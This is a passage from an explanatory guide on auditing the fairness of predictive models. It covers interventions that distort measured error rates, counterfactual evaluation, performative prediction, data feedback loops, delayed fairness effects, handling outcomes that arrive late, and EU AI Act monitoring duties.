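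The auditor then compares the two measures by group. With a risk score, the auditor compares people who have the same score, as in the hospital study. With yes/no records, the auditor can compare recorded rates with survey rates. Suppose a survey in the example finds that 20% of each group admit to an offence, when the true figure is 30%. The recorded rates of 24% and 15% are then 1.2 and 0.75 times the survey rates. Dividing 0.75 by 1.2 gives 0.625, the correct ratio between the recording rates of 50% and 80%. The survey misses a third of offenders, but this doesn't affect the ratio because it misses the same share in both groups.

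Finally, the auditor should report the reversal point next to any evidence about the size of the recording error. In the example, the auditor could write, "People in A appear to offend more, but this would not be true if police were less than 62.5% as likely to record an offender in B as one in A." In the 16-state data, police were 53% as likely to arrest Black offenders as white offenders for robbery, 71% for aggravated assault and 93% for rape. An error large enough to reverse the conclusion is therefore plausible if the records are mostly of robberies, but much less so if they are of rapes.

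## When the forecast changes the outcome or the outcome comes late

Even when a record shows exactly the outcome that matters, it can be the wrong thing to check a forecast against, because acting on the forecast can change the outcome. For example, if a school tutors the students whom a model expects to drop out, and the tutoring keeps them in school, the forecasts look wrong.

Suppose a model flags 100 students in each of two groups, and all of them have a 60% risk of dropping out without help. Help halves the risk but reaches only the first group. If 30 flagged students then drop out in the first group and 60 in the second, the model appears to have raised 70 false alarms in the first group and 40 in the second, even though its forecasts were equally good for both.

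The error rates change too. Suppose each group also has 100 students with a 20% risk, whom the model doesn't flag and nobody helps.

| | Group 1 if nobody had helped | Group 1 as recorded | Group 2 as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropouts among flagged students | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Dropouts among the others | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 60% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 47% | 33% |

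An auditor using the recorded outcomes would conclude that the model serves group 1 worse on both measures, even though only group 1 got help.

### Comparing forecasts with the outcome without help

In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) propose comparing each forecast with what would have happened without the intervention. The true positive rate becomes the share flagged among people who would have had the outcome without the intervention. In the example, that rate is 75% in both groups. Everyone here has an outcome, though under different treatment, unlike with selective labels, where some people have none.

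Help can distort measured error rates even when groups have equal access to it. Coston and colleagues describe a class where boys and girls are equally likely to get a tutor, but tutoring helps only the boys. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will appear to raise more false alarms among boys, because some of the boys it flags are tutored and pass.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without help to the students who got it, so the auditor has to estimate it. The records must contain everything that influenced both the decision to help and the student's risk, as they must when an auditor adjusts for recorded features in bail decisions. Every kind of student must also have had some chance of not getting help, and helping one student must not change another's outcome.

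In the example, every flagged student in group 1 got help, so the auditor couldn't make this estimate. Suppose instead that the school had only 80 places for the 100 flagged students and held a lottery. Of the 20 who missed out, 12 dropped out. An auditor can combine these 20 outcomes with a model of the risk without help:

expected dropouts without help = sum of predicted risks + sum of [(outcome − predicted risk) / chance of missing out]

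The first sum covers all 100 students, and the second covers only the 20 who got no help. The outcome is 1 for a dropout and 0 otherwise. Suppose the auditor's model wrongly predicts a 50% risk for every student, so the first sum is 50. For the 20 students without help, the model predicts 10 dropouts, but 12 dropped out. Each student had a 20% chance of getting no help, so the correction is (12 − 10) / 0.2 = 10. The total is 60, which is correct.

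Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust because it is right on average if either the predicted risks or the students' chances of being left without help are right. With only 20 students left without help, though, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points. If teachers had chosen the 80 students by instinct and recorded no reasons, the remaining 20 would probably have been at lower risk and the estimate would be too low.

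Coston and colleagues applied the method to more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which families to investigate. The outcome was another call about the family within six months. The researchers trained one model on the recorded outcomes of all families and another on those of families that had not been investigated.

The second model was better, and was well calibrated for Black and white families, when judged by the estimated outcomes without an investigation. It looked worse than the first model, and poorly calibrated by race, when judged by recorded outcomes. Black families were more likely to face an investigation, and investigations seem to have lowered the risk of another call, which would explain the difference.

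The researchers couldn't test whether the records contained everything important, so they also looked at children whom the county later placed outside their homes. If staff had investigated the highest-scoring half of calls, they would have missed nearly half of these children using the first model and 27% using the second. This supports the second model if social workers' placement decisions were a good guide to risk.

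Correcting a model to equalise recorded error rates can disadvantage the group that already gets less help. In a simulation, Coston and colleagues gave help to 71% of one group and 40% of the other, and started with a model that was equally good for both. Missed risk, measured as the average of 1 − score among people who would have had the outcome without help, was 50% in each group. A standard correction that equalised the recorded error rates raised it to 58% in the group that got more help and 64% in the other. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* offers a later method (2020) that instead equalises error rates for the outcomes people would have had without help.

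When help should go to the people who would benefit most, the auditor should check how well the model predicts the reduction in risk from helping, not the outcome without help. Suppose tutoring lowers one student's risk of dropping out from 80% to 75% and another's from 40% to 10%. A model that ranks students by their risk without tutoring correctly places the first student higher, but tutoring lowers the second student's risk by six times as much. To find out how each group actually fared, the auditor should use recorded outcomes.

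### Lowering risk instead of predicting it

*Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017) argues that the debate about risk tools in criminal justice has focused too much on accuracy and bias, and that the main ethical question is what the tools are for. A tool built only to predict crime can help a judge decide whom not to release, but it gives little guidance on how to reduce anyone's risk of reoffending.

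A tool's purpose affects which information it uses. Risk tools of the 1970s relied mostly on facts such as age and criminal history, which predict reoffending well but which no programme can change. Later tools added employment and drug use, which often predict reoffending less well but can be used to identify what might help. Barabas and colleagues also point out that people in jail can lose their jobs and family ties can weaken, which makes reoffending more likely. A high score that leads to jail can therefore help cause the reoffending it predicts.

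One proposal is to use statistics to find the causes of crime and ways to reduce it. This is harder than forecasting. People without jobs may reoffend more often, but that doesn't prove that finding them jobs would prevent crime, and a trial may be the only convincing test. Courts also have to make decisions about people before anyone has run that trial. A programme that lowers risk can also be unfair if it works for one group and not another, so it needs an audit too. Still, the proposal gives auditors a good reason to ask what happens after the model flags someone.

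### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's graduation forecasts show that a prediction can be accurate without being proven to help. From 2012 to 2023, the state's education department gave schools a yearly estimate of each middle school student's chance of graduating on time. The estimates used over 40 facts about students and their schools, including test scores, race and family income. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the forecasts for about 215,000 eighth-graders with their actual outcomes.

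The forecasts sorted students well. About 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and just under 70% of those labeled high-risk. The score ranked a random graduate above a random non-graduate about 80% of the time.

The scores understated everyone's chance of graduating, but more so for white students. Among students with an actual chance of 80%, white students scored about 35% and non-white students about 60%. The scores were more accurate for non-white students, yet a school that helped the lowest scorers first would have put them behind white students with the same risk of not graduating.

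To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. Students just inside the high-risk category are nearly identical to those just outside it, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off is probably due to the label. Using 1,888 students near the cut-off, the researchers estimated that being labeled high-risk rather than moderate-risk raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to 11.6. For being labeled moderate-risk rather than low-risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. The labels may have helped a good deal or not at all, and the design provides little evidence about students far from the cut-offs.

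Perdomo and colleagues write that a high-risk label ought to be a self-negating prophecy, because it should lead to help that keeps the student in school. If help had raised the graduation rate of high-risk students from 70% to 90%, the warnings would have been far more useful but would have looked much less accurate. An audit that measured only accuracy would have given the system a lower score because the help worked.

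According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the department didn't tell schools what to do about the scores and didn't systematically record how schools used them. An auditor therefore can't tell which students got help, let alone estimate what would have happened without it.

The researchers also asked whether schools needed individual forecasts. They built one model from all the available information and another only from facts about schools and districts. Each model picked out the 11% of students it ranked most at risk. In the first model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the second's, so the first model was more accurate. But if help raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points in either group, helping 11% of a year group of 65,000 would produce about 360 more graduates with either model. The simpler model's main weakness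 is that it overlooks struggling students in good schools.

### Accurate forecasts that do harm

A forecast can also stay accurate because acting on it hurts people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to reduce radiotherapy for patients with terminal cancer. The hospital predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows and gives radiotherapy only to patients with a good outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most.

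Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and that the hospital used to treat everyone. The survival figures are invented.

| | Fast-growing | Slow-growing | Chance of ranking a survivor above a non-survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive when everyone gets treatment | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Survive under the new policy | 20 | 60 | 71% |

The policy causes 20 patients to die within six months, while the model appears to improve. If fast-growing tumours were more common in one ethnic group, most of the harm would fall on that group. Patients who received poor care in the past can be harmed in the same way. An accurate model predicts poor outcomes for them, and a hospital that responds by withholding treatment makes their outcomes worse.

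van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simple setting where doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that a model with good calibration both before and after its introduction has changed nothing about patients' outcomes. A loss of calibration can therefore be good news. An auditor has to look at how many patients survive in each group as well as how well the model predicts survival.

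Researchers use the term performative prediction for forecasts that influence what they forecast. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate forecasts are always possible in such situations but often undesirable.

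A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a school gives more help to students with higher forecast risks, so that

actual risk = 60% − ½ × forecast risk

A forecast of 40% is exactly right, because 60 − 20 = 40. A forecast of 60% leads to more help and an actual risk of 30%, so it is wrong by 30 points, but 10 fewer students in every 100 drop out than with the 40% forecast. The example shows why accuracy can't be the only goal, although publishing false forecasts would be a poor way to get schools to help.

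### When outputs become training data

A forecast can also affect the next version of the model. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) studies systems that send police to the areas with the most recorded crime. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but one has six recorded offences and the other four. If the police patrol only the first area, they record new offences only there, and the gap in the records keeps growing. Reports from residents weaken this feedback loop but don't remove it.

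In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied a similar loop in image labelling. Some people let a model tag their photos and post them online, where developers collect them to train the next model. Suppose a dataset has 20,000 photos of women in health care, two-thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes the two. A model that always chooses the more likely label labels them all as nurses. If 5,000 new photos arrive and the model tags 4,000 of them, the share labelled as nurses rises from 67% to 72%. A model that labelled a random two-thirds of the photos as nurses would keep the share at 67%.

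They also prove a limit on how far the bias can grow. Let *m* be the number of new examples that people label in each round, *k* the number that the model labels, and *δ* the most bias that one round of training adds to what is in the data. Then, if *δ* doesn't grow as the dataset does,

total amplification ≤ *δ* × (*m* + *k*) / *m*

If one round adds at most 2 points, the total can't exceed 10 points when the model labels 80% of new examples, or 4 points when it labels half.

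The limit does not help when the first model is already badly biased. In the imSitu dataset, Taori and Hashimoto chose activities where women made up 60% to 80% of the people in the images, about 70% overall. The first model predicted women 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that rate rose to 97% when the model labelled 80% of new examples and 95% when it labelled half. For activities with mostly men, the predictions shifted towards men.

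This affects anyone who takes a reference rate from training data. If the model's own labels averaged 95% women over the 16 rounds, the training data would end up about 86% women. The final model would then appear to amplify the share of women by 11 points when measured against these data, compared with 27 points when measured against the original data. The auditor should keep a copy of the data that people labelled and use it as the reference for every later version of the model.

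Language models can learn from their own text too. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, started with a small model trained on 27,752 human-written biographies, then repeatedly trained it on biographies it had written. They measured the gap between how well it recognised men's and women's occupations. In one experiment, the combined gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round and 20.4 after four. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed in the first round, from 42.1% to 42.0%, but had fallen to 33.8% by the fourth.

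The gap therefore gave an earlier warning than the knowledge test. But when the researchers gave the model sample biographies instead of opening words to continue, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model scored 24.6% on the knowledge test, about the same as guessing, so a shrinking gap can mean that a model is getting worse for everyone.

### The delayed effects of fairness rules

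Fairness rules can also change the circumstances of the people they apply to. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) analyses a lender whose borrowers gain credit score points when they repay and lose points when they default. It shows that requiring equal selection rates or equal true positive rates can raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it.

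Suppose a borrower's score rises 50 points if they repay and falls 100 if they default, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. In a group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 50% chance. The lender approves the safest applicants first.

| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in credit score |
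|---|---|
| 20% | +7.0 |
| 50% | +8.5 |
| 80% | +1.0 |
| 100% | −4.0 |

If the lender needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even, it will lend to 20% of the group. A rule that raises that share to 50% helps the group, but one that raises it to 100% leaves many people with debts they can't repay. An audit of selection rates can't distinguish the two rules if both make the rates equal.

Liu and colleagues find that such rules are less likely to cause a decline if the lender underestimates the group's ability to repay, because more of the people it refuses would benefit from a loan. Their model covers one round of lending and assumes that a refusal has no effect on a person's score. They tested it on real credit scores from 2003 but assumed the changes in score. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that limits the probability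 of choosing a model with an unfair long-term effect.

A fairer lending policy is sometimes also better for the lender. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, evaluate each policy twice, first on applicants before it starts and then on the population it creates. In the first evaluation, more fairness usually costs the lender money. In the second, some borrowers have repaid their loans and become better customers, and the gain from this can outweigh the cost.

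Whether the lender benefits from putting more emphasis on fairness depends on how fairness is defined. If it means improving the position of the worse-off group without lending less to anyone else, the lender can benefit when applicants at its break-even point come to cost it less with a loan than without one. If it means equal outcomes, the lender may also lend less to the better-off group, and it benefits only if its gains on one group exceed its losses on the other. In tests with credit score data where only approved loans counted towards the lender's costs, policies with a small emphasis on fairness were worse for both the lender and applicants than fairer policies.

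But a lender can also appear to gain because its predictions become more accurate when borrowers are worse off. Suppose an applicant has a 60% chance of repaying, so a lender that predicts repayment is wrong 40% of the time. After a default, the chance falls to 20%, and a lender that now predicts default is wrong only 20% of the time. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a policy can look better after its introduction for this reason, so an auditor should report changes in each group's ability to repay alongside the lender's results.

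### What to do while the outcomes are missing

Some outcomes aren't known for years. Wisconsin's model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on data from students who had been in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16, the latest cohorts with known graduation outcomes. An auditor can use the waiting period to make sure the eventual comparison will be valid.

On the day of the forecast, the auditor should save each person's score, threshold, model version and group, and later add what help or penalty the person received and when. If a programme has too few places, a lottery among equally eligible people is a fair way to allocate them and lets the auditor estimate what the outcome would have been without help.

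The auditor should then follow each cohort, meaning everyone who received a forecast in the same period, for a fixed time. Until that time is up, the auditor should count a person without the outcome as unfinished rather than negative. Suppose a tool predicts rearrest within two years. The auditor has followed 100 people for the full two years; 10 were rearrested in the first six months and 20 more after that. Another 100 people have been free for only six months, and 10 of them have been rearrested.

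| Method | Calculation | Estimated two-year rearrest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count unfinished cases as negative | 40 / 200 | 20% |
| Drop unfinished cases but keep early arrests | 40 / 110 | 36% |
| Use only people followed for two years | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Combine the two periods | 1 − (180 / 200) × (70 / 90) | 30% |

The second method repeats the error in ProPublica's COMPAS data. The last method uses everyone in both cohorts. It estimates the share who avoid arrest for two years by multiplying the share who avoid it for six months by the share of those who then avoid it for another 18. This assumes that the newer cohort will behave like the older one after the first six months. Using only the older cohort, whose follow-up is complete, avoids that assumption but discards the newest data.

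Outcomes can also arrive faster in one group than in another. For example, a disease may take longer to appear in the records of people who rarely see a doctor. Suppose the tool flags 100 people in each group, of whom 60 will eventually have the outcome. Within a year, 40 of these outcomes appear in the first group but only 20 in the second. The tool then seems to have raised 60 false alarms in the first group and 80 in the second, although both groups will end up with 40.

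The auditor can check for this by plotting, for each group in older cohorts, the share of final outcomes that had appeared after each month. If the delays have stayed the same, the auditor can correct each group's early count by dividing it by that group's share for the same month. Here, 40 / (2/3) and 20 / (1/3) both give 60.

Finally, the auditor and the organisation should agree in advance what will trigger a review and who will do it. A school system might use the following rules.

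| When | What to compare between groups | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | selection rates and the share of flagged students who get help | either gap grows by more than 5 points |
| Every year | early outcomes, such as attendance, after the same length of time | one group does worse than its earlier cohorts by more than the margin of error |
| When a cohort finishes | graduation rates, and error rates with and without a correction for help | graduation falls in any group, or the corrected gap in true positive rates exceeds 10 points |

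Frequent checks produce false alarms. With 12 independent checks a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. Setting the chance at 0.4% per check keeps the yearly chance near 5%. An alarm should start an investigation instead of automatic retraining, because accuracy may have fallen because the intervention worked. If tutoring is keeping flagged students in school, a model retrained on their recorded outcomes may learn that such students don't need tutoring.

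### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on feedback loops and monitoring for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning while in use to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for possible biases, especially where outputs influence future inputs. The Article 10 duty matters for a tool that doesn't learn continuously but whose developer retrains it every year.

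Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must also monitor how it works and tell the provider about risks. The organisations still have to choose a fairness measure, a follow-up time and the size of gap that requires action, because these articles don't prescribe them.

The AI Act's main high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a note from the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety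 laws.

The postponement covers Articles 10, 15 and 26. The monitoring duty in Article 72 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems are also postponed, so the duty seems to start on the same dates in practice. If an outcome takes four years to arrive, a provider that starts keeping records in December 2027 will not have a complete cohort until the end of 2031.
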